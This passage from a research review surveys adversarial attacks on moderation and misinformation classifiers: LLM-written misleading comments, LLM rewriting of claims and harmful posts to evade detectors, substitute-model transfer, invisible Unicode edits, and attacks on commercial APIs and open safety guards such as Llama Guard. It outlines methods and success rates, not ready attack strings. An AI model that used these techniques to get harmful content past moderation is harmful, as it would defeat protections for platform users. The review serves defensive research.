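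Comments chosen this way matched or beat both CopyCat and MALCOM in nearly all cases, including when Koren and colleagues measured influence on a substitute. The attacker needs no generator, but still needs the labelled collection and a detector to run every candidate comment through. Koren and colleagues took the comments from the same collection as the target articles, so their results also depend on shared data. As another reason for using real comments, they report that synthetic ones can be identified with 99% accuracy.

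### Language models as writers of comments

MALCOM dates from 2020, when producing a plausible comment for any given article required a purpose-built generator. A large language model can now write one from a short instruction. *On the Risk of Evidence Pollution for Malicious Social Text Detection* (2024) describes several such instructions, including ones to write comments with a set stance and to imitate an echo chamber in which users repeat one another's views.

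In *CogniDir*, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025) tested how much damage comments written by prompted language models do. They gave three open models a news item and one of its comments, and asked for a new comment that would mislead readers about whether the story was true. The models received no feedback from the detector, so the attacker did not have to query it or train a substitute for it.

The average attack success rate against Tong and colleagues' own detector rose from 14.5% with no malicious comments to 28.7% with three. The 14.5% presumably reflects the detector's ordinary errors, so the three comments added about 14 percentage points. That is much less than the 38 points that MALCOM added on GossipCop's hidden detectors, although the data, languages and detectors differ.

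Some other detectors lost far more accuracy. On Weibo16, a collection of Chinese social media posts, dEFEND's F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) fell from 0.90 to 0.73, while Dual-CAN's fell from 0.90 to 0.37. The test set had only 182 news items, but the gap between the two detectors is too large to ignore. An attacker who relies on prompting alone can harm one detector seriously and another only modestly, and can't tell in advance which kind a platform uses.

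These results seem to conflict with MALCOM's own test, in which fluent, relevant comments had almost no effect. The results probably differ because Tong and colleagues instructed a language model to write misleading comments, while MALCOM without its attack module imitates ordinary ones. A language model can follow such an instruction without any information about the detector.

To make attacks more dependable, researchers still give the language model information about a detector. Ahmed and Spezzano (2026), in *A New Attack Surface*, calculate which words push a detector towards "false" or "real", then ask a language model to write a natural comment that uses them. They report higher success rates than existing methods, including MALCOM and copied comments. The language model replaces MALCOM's generator, so the attacker no longer has to train one, but they still need a detector to analyse.

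Automatic text generation has therefore removed most of the labour that made it impractical to write comments by hand for hundreds of articles. Somebody still has to post the comments, and finding out which ones work takes labelled data and a substitute model. An attacker who skips that testing has to accept a lower and less predictable success rate.

### Language models as rewriters

Attackers who already have a message need no other starting text, so a language model helps them by reducing the number of queries needed to edit it. It can rephrase a whole sentence at once, while TextBugger tries one word at a time and uses a query for each attempt.

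Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, allowed 50 queries per text, based on estimates that social networks let a user post 10 to 100 times a day. Their method, TREPAT, uses a small open language model to rephrase each part of the text. The simple version submits the rephrased text as it is. The full version splits each rephrasing into small changes, such as replacing "discontent" with "unease", and combines them step by step, keeping the five versions that lower the classifier's score most.

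The table shows results for attacks on classifiers built on BERT. The comparison method, BERT-ATTACK, replaces single words with alternatives from a language model. The query counts are averages that include failed attempts.

| Texts | Average length | BERT-ATTACK | TREPAT, simple | TREPAT, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with propaganda | 24 words | 35%, 40 queries | 56%, 26 queries | 39%, 28 queries |
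| Claims with evidence | 41 words | 31%, 47 queries | 64%, 25 queries | 44%, 34 queries |
| Twitter threads with rumours | 320 words | 5%, 49 queries | 17%, 45 queries | 14%, 45 queries |
| Partisan news articles | 709 words | 0%, 50 queries | 30%, 38 queries | 19%, 44 queries |

BERT-ATTACK fails on long articles because it uses up its queries ranking the words before it changes any. The advantage of rephrasing depends on the query limit. With 250 queries per text, a method designed for unlimited queries overtook TREPAT.

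The simple version fools the classifier more often but changes more of the text. On the propaganda sentences, it scored 0.54 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, while the full version scored 0.71. Two linguists compared TREPAT's successful texts with those of the best word-replacing method for each task. When they had a preference, they judged that TREPAT had kept the meaning better in 64% to 75% of cases.

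TREPAT needs a score after every query. Przybyła and colleagues chose this design so that companies could use the method to test their own filters, but an ordinary user, who sees only that a post is gone, could not use it directly.

Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues (2025), in *CAMOUFLAGE*, removed that obstacle. Their attack uses two copies of the language model GPT-4o, one to rewrite a claim and the other to revise the first one's instructions based on the failed attempts. The attacker can query the target up to ten times and sees only whether it labels the claim true or false. They tested the attack on four fact-checking systems, which search for evidence and compare the claim with it. These included ClaimBuster, an early public system, and the commercial service Perplexity.

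Bethany and colleagues took 500 political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The attack caused errors on 20% of the statements that Perplexity had judged correctly, 30% and 40% for two academic systems, and 97% for ClaimBuster. The ClaimBuster figure is high partly because it often answered that it had too little information, which Bethany and colleagues counted as an error. Without the second copy of GPT-4o, the success rates were 15%, 20%, 36% and 95%, so most of the effect came from simple rewriting.

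Older methods, including TextBugger and DeepWordBug, flipped at most 3.9% on the three newer systems. These methods need scores, which the targets didn't provide, so Bethany and colleagues had to prepare the attacks on a substitute. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison not entirely fair. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, reports the same success rates, with a margin of error of about four points on the newer systems.

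Ten queries is far fewer than the 100 to 300 that label-only word replacement used on 43-word news items. The success rates are also much lower, although fact-checking systems that search for evidence differ from a single BERT classifier as targets.

The highest recent figures come from texts that had already got past a moderation system. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected 5,002 posts from Chinese online shopping, social media and local-service platforms, all of which the platforms' moderation had missed until users reported them. They sorted the posts into 229 groups with similar content and disguises. A language model then rewrote the posts in each group over twelve rounds, using the target's decisions to improve the group's shared strategy.

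The targets were language models acting as moderators. After twelve rounds, an average of 80.3% of the rewritten posts got past seven large models and still conveyed the harmful message. Six versions of smaller open models let through 91.2%. Abusive posts were the hardest to get past the large models, at 62.5%, and pornographic ones the easiest, at 91.7%. These rates include rewritten posts whose originals the model would have missed anyway, so they don't show how much the rewriting helped.

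The groups have about 22 posts each. If the attacker submits every post in every round, twelve rounds take about 260 queries per group, or only 12 per post. The attacker can then apply the finished strategy to new messages of the same kind. But these attackers start with examples of disguises that have worked on a real platform, which people had to invent first.

### What rewriting can do to a message

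For an attacker who wants to spread a particular message, the main risk of rewriting is that the message changes. *AtomEval* (2026) re-examines attacks in which language models rewrite false claims, and concludes that the usual success rates are too high because some rewrites counted as successes no longer make the original claim. The rewrites in *CAMOUFLAGE*, for example, passed automatic checks for equal meaning but used words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially" more often than the originals. "The bridge has reportedly collapsed" is a weaker claim than "the bridge has collapsed", so a fact-checker that treats the two differently is not necessarily wrong.

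The texts also became harder to read. Their scores on a common readability scale, where higher means easier, fell from 64 to between 40 and 43, roughly from the level of a 13-year-old's schoolbook to that of a university text. That may not matter for a political claim, but it would for an advertisement that people need to understand at a glance.

Insults and crude material are also hard to rewrite with a language model. Przybyła and colleagues found that language models often replaced sensitive or toxic wording with euphemisms that no longer suited the text. Jian and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp for rewriting partly because it was less cautious than the leading models and completed most of the rewrites. A harasser can also choose a less cautious model, but has to check each rewrite, because an insult that has become polite gets past the classifier but no longer insults its target.

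## Laboratory tests of attacks prepared on a substitute model

An attacker who doesn't have the target's weights can run HotFlip, GBDA or the trigger search only on a substitute model, and has to rely on the attack transferring to the target. In the false-news experiments of Le and colleagues, comments with triggers got articles labelled as real about 94% of the time on the detector used to prepare the comments, and 77% of the time on hidden detectors.

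### Obtaining a substitute

The simplest way to get a substitute is to train one on a public collection of labelled texts. Li and colleagues did this for TextBugger, using about 25,000 Wikipedia comments from a public competition, half of them toxic. Such training requires no queries to the target, but the attack then depends on the target having learned similar patterns from its own data.

An attacker can also copy the target by sending it many texts, recording its answers and training a substitute on them. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, describe three measures of such a copy:

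- Accuracy is how often the copy gives the correct label.
- Fidelity is how often it gives the same label as the target, whether right or wrong.
- Transferability is how often a text that fools the copy also fools the target.

An evader needs attacks that transfer from the substitute to the target model. High fidelity on ordinary texts doesn't guarantee this, because two models can give the same outputs on those texts and still give different ones when a text contains a misspelling or an odd synonym.

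Copying a model can take many queries, and on a live platform each query would be a post. Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour. For the 47 that deal with image classifiers, they list query budgets of up to about a million. They describe the work outside image classification as scattered, so it is hard to say how many queries copying a text classifier would take. Suppose it took 10,000, and that attacking the target directly took 100 per text, the smallest budget that Guo, Zhong and colleagues allowed for news items. Copying would then save queries only after about 100 texts, even if every text that fooled the copy also fooled the target.

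Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, were trying to test the models of large technology companies when they realised that they did not know how to train a substitute. They didn't know where the companies' training data came from, what share of it belonged to each class, or which architecture (type of network) the companies used. The substitute can match the target or differ from it on each of these three points, which makes eight possible situations, and the attacker normally can't tell which one applies.

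In about 13,000 tests, Alecci and colleagues found that a mismatch in any of the three made attacks noticeably less successful. Their experiments used only images, so the effect may be larger or smaller for text. But mismatched data is a problem for text too, because researchers have built hate-speech datasets in different ways, and a model trained on one often does poorly on another.

### Why some texts transfer and others don't

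Yuan, Zheng and colleagues made the most systematic comparison for text in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020). They trained 63 classifiers on the same news items and film reviews, so that only the design of the models varied. They then attacked each model by replacing words with synonyms, and tested 500 texts that had fooled it on the other models. With an attack called PWWS, news items that had fooled one model fooled another 35% of the time on average.

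The tokeniser, which splits text into units, mattered most to transfer. A synonym may be a single rare word in one model and several familiar pieces in another, so the same edit can affect the two quite differently. Using PWWS on news items, Yuan and colleagues compared each transfer rate with the rate between two copies of the target that differed only in their random starting weights. A different tokeniser lowered transfer by 29 percentage points, a different architecture by 20, different word vectors by 9 and a different number of layers by 7. A second attack, a genetic algorithm, gave the same order, but no reduction exceeded 5 points. How much a wrong guess about the target's design reduces transfer therefore depends heavily on the attack method.

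The table shows transfer between types of model on news items, again with PWWS. LSTMs are recurrent networks, and CNNs are networks that scan for short patterns. The BERT family includes two close relatives of BERT.

| Text prepared on | Fooled LSTMs | Fooled CNNs | Fooled the BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 45% | 35% | 19% |
| CNN | 34% | 44% | 17% |
| BERT family | 36% | 35% | 40% |

An attacker with a small, old-fashioned substitute would therefore fail more than four times in five against a BERT model. Yuan and colleagues found that BERT models spread their attention over more of the words in a text, so changing a few words is less likely to change the answer. Pre-training on large amounts of text probably also makes them harder to fool. All these rates somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because they count every altered text that the target got wrong, including any it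 would have got wrong without the changes.

An attack is more likely to work on the target if it is prepared on several substitutes at once. Yuan and colleagues averaged the scores of a group of models and searched for edits that made the averaged prediction wrong. In some cases, the resulting texts transferred better than texts prepared on a model with the same design as the target. Adding models beyond the sixth brought little further gain.

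### Triggers on models they were not made for

A universal trigger works on many texts but not necessarily on many models. Wallace and colleagues tested triggers across both texts and models, and the results differed sharply between tasks.

The best transfer came from models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Wallace and colleagues searched for one-word triggers using the averaged gradients of two models, then tried the words on a third, which used a different kind of word vector. On pairs in which the second sentence did follow from the first, the third model's accuracy fell from 91% to about 1% or less with each of the five best triggers, a slightly larger loss than in the two models used for the search. On pairs that contradicted each other, the average loss was only 19 points. All three models had trained on the same collection, so the triggers mostly exploited accidental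 word associations the models shared.

Results were much less regular for question answering, where the trigger had to make a model return an answer the attacker had chosen. A trigger's success on the model used to find it did not predict its success on a hidden model with different word vectors. A trigger for "why" questions worked 32% of the time on the original model and 50% on the hidden one, while the success rate of a trigger for "who" questions fell from 48% to 4%.

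Later work on language models is more discouraging for attackers. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested triggers that make chat models comply with harmful requests. Across 13 openly released models, the triggers transferred poorly and inconsistently. Getting a chat model to comply is a different task from fooling a classifier, but attackers can't safely assume that a published trigger will work on an untested model.

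### A company that attacks its customers' classifier

*Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (Xu, Broda and colleagues, 2022) covers a case in which the platform is the attacker, whereas in most of these scenarios a user attacks the platform's classifier. Consumer groups can use a classifier to find unfair clauses in a platform's terms of service, so the company has a reason to word those clauses in a way the classifier misses.

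Unlike a spammer, such a company has no account to lose, can revise its terms for months, and can run any publicly available detector on its own computers. Few customers read the terms, since reading them properly takes about 45 minutes on average. But the clause also has to work as part of a contract. One published example inserts "may vote against" into the middle of a sentence that limits liability, and a company's lawyers would probably not want that wording.

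Xu and colleagues used a collection of 100 contracts from online platforms, in which roughly one clause in ten was unfair, and trained a version of BERT for legal texts on 40 of them. With full access to this model, they found an eight-token trigger that cut its detection score for unfair clauses from 80% to 17%. They also built a trigger without using the model, from the eight words most characteristic of fair clauses in the training data. That trigger cut the score to about 60%, a drop about a third as large. The contracts are public, so a company could train its own substitute model on them. But Xu and colleagues did not test either trigger on a second detector, so the experiment doesn't show how well a trigger prepared on a substitute would work against a different model.

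They also asked 19 people to pick out the altered sentence from four. Participants found triggers containing word fragments or special symbols more than 90% of the time. Leaving such tokens out of the search made the triggers harder to notice but slightly less effective. The participants knew to look for an alteration, so ordinary customers would presumably notice fewer triggers, though a consumer lawyer might notice more.

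### From laboratory models to online services

In the experiments above, researchers tested models they had trained themselves. Li and colleagues also prepared texts on their own models and sent them to services whose internal workings they couldn't see. The table shows the share of toxic-comment attacks that succeeded. Logistic regression is a simple model that adds up weights for individual words.

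| Target | Prepared on logistic regression | Prepared on a CNN | Prepared on an LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model used for preparation | 92% | 83% | 95% |
| Perspective | 38% | 26% | 23% |
| IBM's classifier | 32% | 27% | 27% |
| Facebook's fastText | 29% | 26% | 26% |
| Aylien | 50% | 53% | 31% |
| ParallelDots | 54% | 51% | 28% |

Texts prepared to change the sentiment of film reviews did no better, with success rates of 15% to 40% across five services.

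The attack almost always worked on the attacker's own model but failed on Perspective 60% to 75% of the time. The higher success rates against Aylien and ParallelDots may not be entirely due to the attack, because both services misclassified more than a quarter of the unaltered comments. For four of the five targets, texts prepared on the simplest substitute model worked best, so an attacker gains little by training a more complex one.

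Li and colleagues trained IBM's classifier and fastText on the same comments as their substitute models, because neither came with a toxicity model. Attacks transferred to these two no better than to Perspective, so shared training data helped less than the trigger experiments might suggest. It probably helps a trigger more than a misspelling, because a trigger exploits a pattern in the data, while the effect of a misspelling depends on how the model handles unknown words.

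Li and colleagues conclude that attackers can get around the usage limits of online services by preparing attacks on a substitute model. That is true for attackers with many interchangeable messages, who can accept the failures. An attacker who needs to get one particular message through has roughly a one in three chance of success, and further versions prepared on the same substitute may well fail for the same reason as the first.

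### Moderation models that anyone can download

Some developers now publish the weights of models built for moderation. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) dates Google's ShieldGemma to 2024 and Meta's Llama Guard 4 to April 2025. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. If a platform runs one of these models unchanged, an attacker who knows this can download it and gain white-box access to the platform's classifier. The attacker then doesn't need a substitute model or attacks that transfer from one.

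Attacks can succeed far less often when they are prepared on a substitute model. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) attacked Llama Guard 2, an earlier model in Meta's series with eight billion parameters. Their method shifts each token's vector in the direction that raises the model's loss, then replaces the shifted vector with the nearest real token. The attack succeeded 80.5% of the time with gradients from Llama Guard 2 itself, but at most 15% of the texts transferred when they were prepared on BERT or its relative RoBERTa. Yuan and colleagues found similar rates when they tested texts from small models on the BERT family.

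The 80.5% is probably higher than an evader could achieve on a platform. The test texts were machine-written statements about minority groups, and Llama Guard 2 classified only 69% of them correctly before any attack, compared with about half for random guessing. The texts also included harmless statements, so the rate for toxic ones alone may differ. But a determined individual could get the equipment. Furniturewala and Zubiaga ran each experiment on a single data-centre graphics processor, of a type anyone can rent by the hour.

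A platform may also adapt the model before using it. Llama Guard 2 sorts texts by its own list of harms, which matched the categories of ordinary toxic comments so poorly that Furniturewala and Zubiaga left their collection of Wikipedia comments out of this test. A platform that wanted to catch everyday insults would probably have to train the model further. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the platform writes its own policy and gives it to the model along with each post. An attacker who has the weights but not the exact policy can compute gradients only with a guessed policy, although the platform's published rules would make guessing easier.

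One result gives a rough idea of how often attacks still work after a small change to the model. Llama Guard 2 has 1,024 attention heads, components that control which tokens influence one another. Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off the head that contributed most to the attack's success, and accuracy on the altered texts rose by 37 percentage points. Most of the texts that had fooled the original model would therefore still have fooled the modified one. A change made for reasons unrelated to the attack might well stop fewer attacks, though retraining the whole model on a platform's own data could stop more.

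Having the model's weights mainly reduces the number of queries an attacker must send to the target. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024), an attack that used neither the weights nor a substitute model succeeded against the first Llama Guard 59% of the time with five added tokens and 87% with twenty, after 320 queries. An attacker with the weights can make all those attempts in private and post only the final version.

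### What a substitute adds to guessing

An attacker who doesn't want to train a substitute can guess which words to change. When Li and colleagues altered a random 10% of the words in each comment, they fooled their own toxicity models only about 1% of the time. But an attacker doesn't have to choose at random. The words that TextBugger ranked as most important in toxic comments were mostly swear words, which anyone could have picked out without a model.

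A substitute can help more with other kinds of text, where the decisive words are less obvious. Yuan and colleagues used a group of six substitutes to derive general rules that each replace a word with a synonym in texts of a given class. They tried every allowed replacement in the training texts and recorded how far, on average, it lowered the group's score for the correct label. The attacker applies the strongest rules to a new text until 30% of its words have changed, without querying the target. For comparison, they also derived rules by counting how often each word occurs with each label, which requires the labelled data but no model.

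The table compares the share of texts on which each kind of rule succeeded with the shares for PWWS and the genetic algorithm when they query the target directly.

| Method | Queries per text | News, all 63 models | News, BERT | Film reviews, all 63 models | Film reviews, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from word counts | 0 | 40% | 20% | 79% | 45% |
| Rules from six substitutes | 0 | 69% | 33% | 88% | 58% |
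| PWWS | about 100 to 180 | 69% | 33% | 92% | 79% |
| Genetic algorithm | about 130 to 500 | 82% | 66% | 96% | 93% |

The substitutes added 29 points over word counts on news items but only 9 on film reviews, where words of praise and complaint are already strong clues to the answer. Against BERT they added 13 points on both. On news items the rules did as well as PWWS, which needed about 176 queries per text. The 63 targets include the six substitutes, which slightly inflates the rules' results. But in a separate test on judging sentence pairs, rules found the same way succeeded 68% to 74% of the time on three models that weren't used to find them.

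These results depend on conditions that an outsider may not be able to meet. The rules come from the same data the target models were trained on, and 30% is a large share of the words to change. In the published examples, "President Bush" becomes "Chairman Bush" and "Nortel Networks" becomes "Nortel Web". A spammer who wants readers to recognise a brand name would have to check every text these rules produce.

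A substitute model, like MALCOM's generator, is worth the effort of building only for someone planning many attacks, such as a spammer with thousands of different messages. A harasser with a single insult to post can misspell the offensive word by hand in a few seconds.

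## Tests against commercial classification services

An attacker who prepares texts on a substitute model can't know in advance whether they will also fool the real target. A commercial classification service largely removes that problem, because the attacker can send every version to the service itself and read the score. Sending abusive text to these services is also normal, since customers have to do it to find out what the services catch. Researchers have tested them this way since 2017, but the makers have changed the models so much that most of the early results no longer apply.

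### Editing insults by hand

In early 2017, Perspective had a demonstration page where anyone could type a phrase and see its toxicity score. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues altered the insults in nine of the page's sample phrases using misspellings, dots and spaces. The average score fell from 85% to 14% (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017).

The model's scores seem to have depended more on particular words than on the meaning of the phrase. When Hosseini and colleagues added "not" to the phrases, so that "It's stupid and wrong" became "It's not stupid and wrong", the average score fell only to 76%. An attacker can fool a model that depends this heavily on one word just by making that word unrecognisable.

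The test shows that the attack can work, but nine phrases are too few to establish a success rate. The attacker keeps trying changes until the score drops, and the paper doesn't report how many attempts that took. Perspective was somewhat more robust to random misspellings. But a change that worked in one phrase was likely to work in others, so an attacker could build a list of working misspellings and reuse them in any number of posts without further queries.

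A list of edited phrases that fool a classifier loses its value when the developer updates the model. Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, resubmitted the phrases from 2017 and got high toxicity scores. They posted their paper in 2025, but its newest references date from 2019, so the old edits probably stopped working within about two years.

Kahu and Ahuja then looked for edits that still worked. They altered 20,705 tweets and counted how many dropped out of the "toxic" band, which they set at scores above 0.66. Typos in the most toxic words moved 31% of the tweets out of this band, and changes to the spaces between words moved almost 80%. Combining two kinds of edit gave the highest figure, 87%, but this includes tweets so heavily altered that Perspective returned no score. A platform could hold such posts for review instead of publishing them. The evidence that the altered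 tweets stayed readable is also weak, because it comes only from classmates who saw some examples in a presentation and agreed that the hateful meaning had survived.

### TextBugger in 2018

Li and colleagues automated the search for edits and ran TextBugger directly against the services. The table shows their results for Perspective and for four services that classify film reviews as positive or negative. For comparison, they ran DeepWordBug, which changed 10% of the words in each text.

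| Service | Texts | TextBugger's success | Words changed | Time per text | DeepWordBug's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Film reviews | 100% | 1.2% | 4.61 seconds | 68.1% |
| Microsoft Azure | Film reviews | 100% | 5.7% | 23 seconds | 56.3% |
| IBM | Film reviews | 97.1% | 8.6% | 99 seconds | 34.5% |
| Google | Film reviews | 70.1% | 1.9% | 33 seconds | 43.6% |
| Perspective | Toxic comments | 60.1% | 5.6% | 103 seconds | 33.5% |

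TextBugger needed to change only two or three words in a review of average length to fool Amazon's service. Google's service looks the most robust of the four on these reviews, but the attack succeeded against it 86.9% of the time on a second set of much shorter reviews.

The edits mostly preserved the texts' meaning. Li and colleagues showed crowd workers a mix of original texts and altered texts that had fooled a classifier. The workers correctly labeled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts, and noticed only about 30% of the edits.

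The 100% figures have little to do with moderation because they come from sentiment services, which companies use to follow opinions about their products. Amazon introduced a separate service for toxic text only in 2023. In the 2018 toxicity tests, TextBugger succeeded less often, at 60.1% against Perspective, 68.4% against a service from Aylien and 82.1% against one from ParallelDots. The Aylien and ParallelDots services made many errors even on unedited comments, and TextBugger had to change 32% of the words to reach its result against Aylien.

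Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which replied that they would fix the problems in the next version.

### Characters that readers can't see

A misspelling is visible, so an attacker has to balance its effect on the classifier against its effect on readers. Some edits avoid this compromise by changing the stored characters but not what appears on the screen. Unicode, the international standard for storing characters as numbers, includes characters that display nothing and letters from different alphabets that look the same. A word with an invisible character inside it looks unchanged to a reader, but the classifier receives a different string.

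Boucher and colleagues developed an attack that can insert invisible characters, substitute look-alike letters, or add control characters that reorder or delete text on the screen. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) describes this attack and uses it against fact-checking systems. As with misspellings, the targeted model treats the altered words as unknown or splits them into the wrong pieces. The attacker chooses the edits with a search similar to a genetic algorithm, which requires the model's scores but not its weights.

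*Invisible Threats* (2023) reports that invisible characters had affected language tools from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft in earlier work, including Google Translate. In Kahu and Ahuja's test of Perspective, invisible characters moved 47% of the tweets out of the toxic band, compared with 31% for typos. This took many more added characters than the typos did, but a reader would not have seen them.

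These edits can only work on a platform if the characters survive posting. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that both invisible and look-alike characters survived delivery over SMS and its successor, RCS, and that the messages looked the same on Android phones and iPhones. A website, however, can delete or replace unusual characters as soon as a user submits a post. Kahu and Ahuja suggest this defense, and an attacker who tests only the classification service would not find out whether a platform uses it.

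### A target that kept changing

Most of these results are for models that nobody can test any more. According to *Critical Perspectives* (2023), Jigsaw published its findings on a "new generation" model for Perspective in 2022, four years after TextBugger.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, report that Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing a list of changes or letting users keep requesting an older version. It announced updates only in an online group, which it said could not cover every one. Retraining could change the results substantially. When other researchers rescored an unchanged, well-known collection of prompts for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 had gone the other way. The number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%.

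Repeated attacks are hard to interpret when the service has changed its model. If an edited comment scored 0.3 in 2018 and 0.8 in 2022, the developer may have fixed the weakness, or the new model may give higher scores to all comments of that kind. To tell which happened, a researcher has to score the unedited comment with the new model too.

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, after which researchers will no longer be able to test attacks on it. Jigsaw stopped considering requests for access or larger quotas in February 2026 and is not helping users move to another service. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, but these can't be used to find out how it would have scored a new edit.

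### Thirteen systems in 2026

Yang and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They ran three attacks, DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler, against thirteen moderation systems. DeepWordBug's evasion rate was 32.4% on Perspective, 18.5% on OpenAI's omni-moderation model and 5.2% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose language model from Google.

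Yang and colleagues' figure for DeepWordBug on Perspective is almost identical to its 33.5% success rate in 2018, but the two figures measure different things. In 2018, Perspective classified 98.7% of the comments correctly before any edit, so nearly all of DeepWordBug's successes were due to the edits. Yang and colleagues count every harmful text that a system failed to detect after editing, including those it would have missed without the edits.

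Their test collection has 249 harmful sentences of up to ten words. They don't give an overall miss rate for the unedited sentences, only separate rates for five overlapping kinds of harm. These are enough for a rough check. The percentages for insults fit a group of 138 sentences, of which Perspective missed 53 without any edit. Those 53 alone make up 21.3% of the whole collection, so the edits can have added at most

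32.4% − 21.3% = 11.1 percentage points

The real figure is lower if Perspective also missed sentences that were not insults. The table repeats the calculation for six of the systems, on the assumption that Yang and colleagues used the same sentences and settings for the edited and unedited tests.

| System | Unedited insults missed, out of 138 | DeepWordBug's evasion rate, all 249 sentences | Most that the edits can have added |
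|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 54 | 32.9% | 11 points |
| Perspective | 53 | 32.4% | 11 points |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 31 | 18.5% | 6 points |
| Amazon Comprehend | 30 | 17.3% | 5 points |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 9.2% | 3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 | 5.2% | 1 point |

Perspective would have missed at least 65% of the sentences that appeared to evade it even without the edits. Of the sentences it would otherwise have caught, the edits got at most about 14% through. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the edits caused at most two additional misses out of 249 sentences.

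TextBugger's evasion rate on Perspective was 32.5%, and TextFooler's, in a version that Yang and colleagues label as using look-alike letters, was 32.8%. The three attacks choose and alter words differently, so such similar rates also suggest that the edits did not cause most of the evasion.

The services may have become much more robust since 2018, but differences between the tests make this uncertain. Li and colleagues used comments with an average of 55 words, while a sentence of ten words or fewer gives an attack far fewer words to change. Yang and colleagues set a fixed threshold of 0.5 for services that return a score. At a lower threshold, Perspective would have missed fewer of the unedited insults but also flagged more harmless text.

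The low rates also do not mean that these systems are hard to evade in general. Yang and colleagues' own method, which changes how the text looks, reduced detection to below 1% across the systems within three attempts, while most people could still recognise the harmful message.

*HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight hate-speech detectors on 7,838 machine-written texts and showed that attackers could avoid detection by combining a language model with adversarial edits. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work and compared OpenAI's omni-moderation with its predecessor. The newer model was only slightly more robust to such attacks, which could still defeat it.

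Becker and colleagues had a language model label their new texts as hateful or not, because they could not label them all by hand. On the original collection, the model's labels differed from the human labels 13.6% of the time, most often because it labeled a harmless text hateful. When a detector correctly passes such a text, the result may look like a miss. This is another reason to compare results on edited texts with results on the same texts before editing.

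### What services miss without any attack

The high baseline in the 2026 comparison also appears in an earlier audit that included longer texts. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services between March and August 2024, using about five million queries. It did not try to evade the services, but measured how well they judged existing texts, how scores changed when the name of one social group replaced another, and how much single words contributed to a score. The table gives the error rates on existing texts from two collections. Civil Comments consists of fairly long comments with mostly explicit abuse, while SBIC focuses on indirectly expressed stereotypes and hostility.

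| Service | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | SBIC: hateful texts missed | SBIC: harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% | 8% | 25% | 13% |
| Perspective | 21% | 3% | 55% | 22% |
| OpenAI | 26% | 17% | 53% | 9% |
| Microsoft Azure | 28% | 20% | 42% | 32% |
| Google Cloud | 2% | 58% | 22% | 50% |

Perspective and OpenAI's service missed more than half of the indirect hate speech. DeepWordBug got a smaller share of texts past each service in 2026, although the texts differed. People willing to replace a slur with an insinuation therefore have less need for an attack algorithm. But insinuation doesn't help a spammer who has to name a product, or a harasser who wants to use a particular insult.

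Google's service missed very little of the explicit abuse, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless comments. In one set of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it labelled 385 as toxic. An evasion test that used only toxic texts would make such a service look robust, even though few platforms could accept removing so many ordinary posts. Attack success rates are hard to compare between services without data on how often each one flags harmless text.

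The audit also found that the services often relied on words for groups of people, such as "black", to predict hate speech. Like Perspective's reaction to negated insults in 2017, this suggests that single words can still strongly influence the score.

### What a service gives an attacker that a platform does not

All the services in the audit return confidence scores, usually one for each type of harm, and TextBugger and DeepWordBug need such scores. Perspective can also return a separate score for each sentence, which would save an attacker some of the queries that TextBugger uses to rank sentences.

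Queries are also fast and cheap. The table applies the limits and prices that Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues list to the earlier TextBugger example, which used 90 queries on a 55-word comment. It assumes about 300 characters per query.

| Service | Queries per second | Shortest time for 90 queries | Cost of 90 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 4 seconds | Free |
| Amazon Comprehend | 20 | 5 seconds | 3 cents |
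| Azure Content Moderator, paid version | 10 | 9 seconds | 4 cents |
| Google Cloud | 10 | 9 seconds | 14 cents |
| Perspective | 1 | 90 seconds | Free |

Some users had much faster access to Perspective. Kahu and Ahuja started with 10 queries per second and received 50 when they asked for more. For all five services, the cost of the queries is trivial even if the attack fails and restarts several times.

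On a social network, each of the 90 queries would be a post. At the limits of 10 to 100 posts a day that Przybyła and colleagues assumed, a single account would need one to nine days to send them, and more than a human lifetime to send the audit's five million queries. Other users could also see and report the posts. With a classification service, nobody else sees the failed attempts, and a long series of abusive texts looks much like a test by a customer or researcher.

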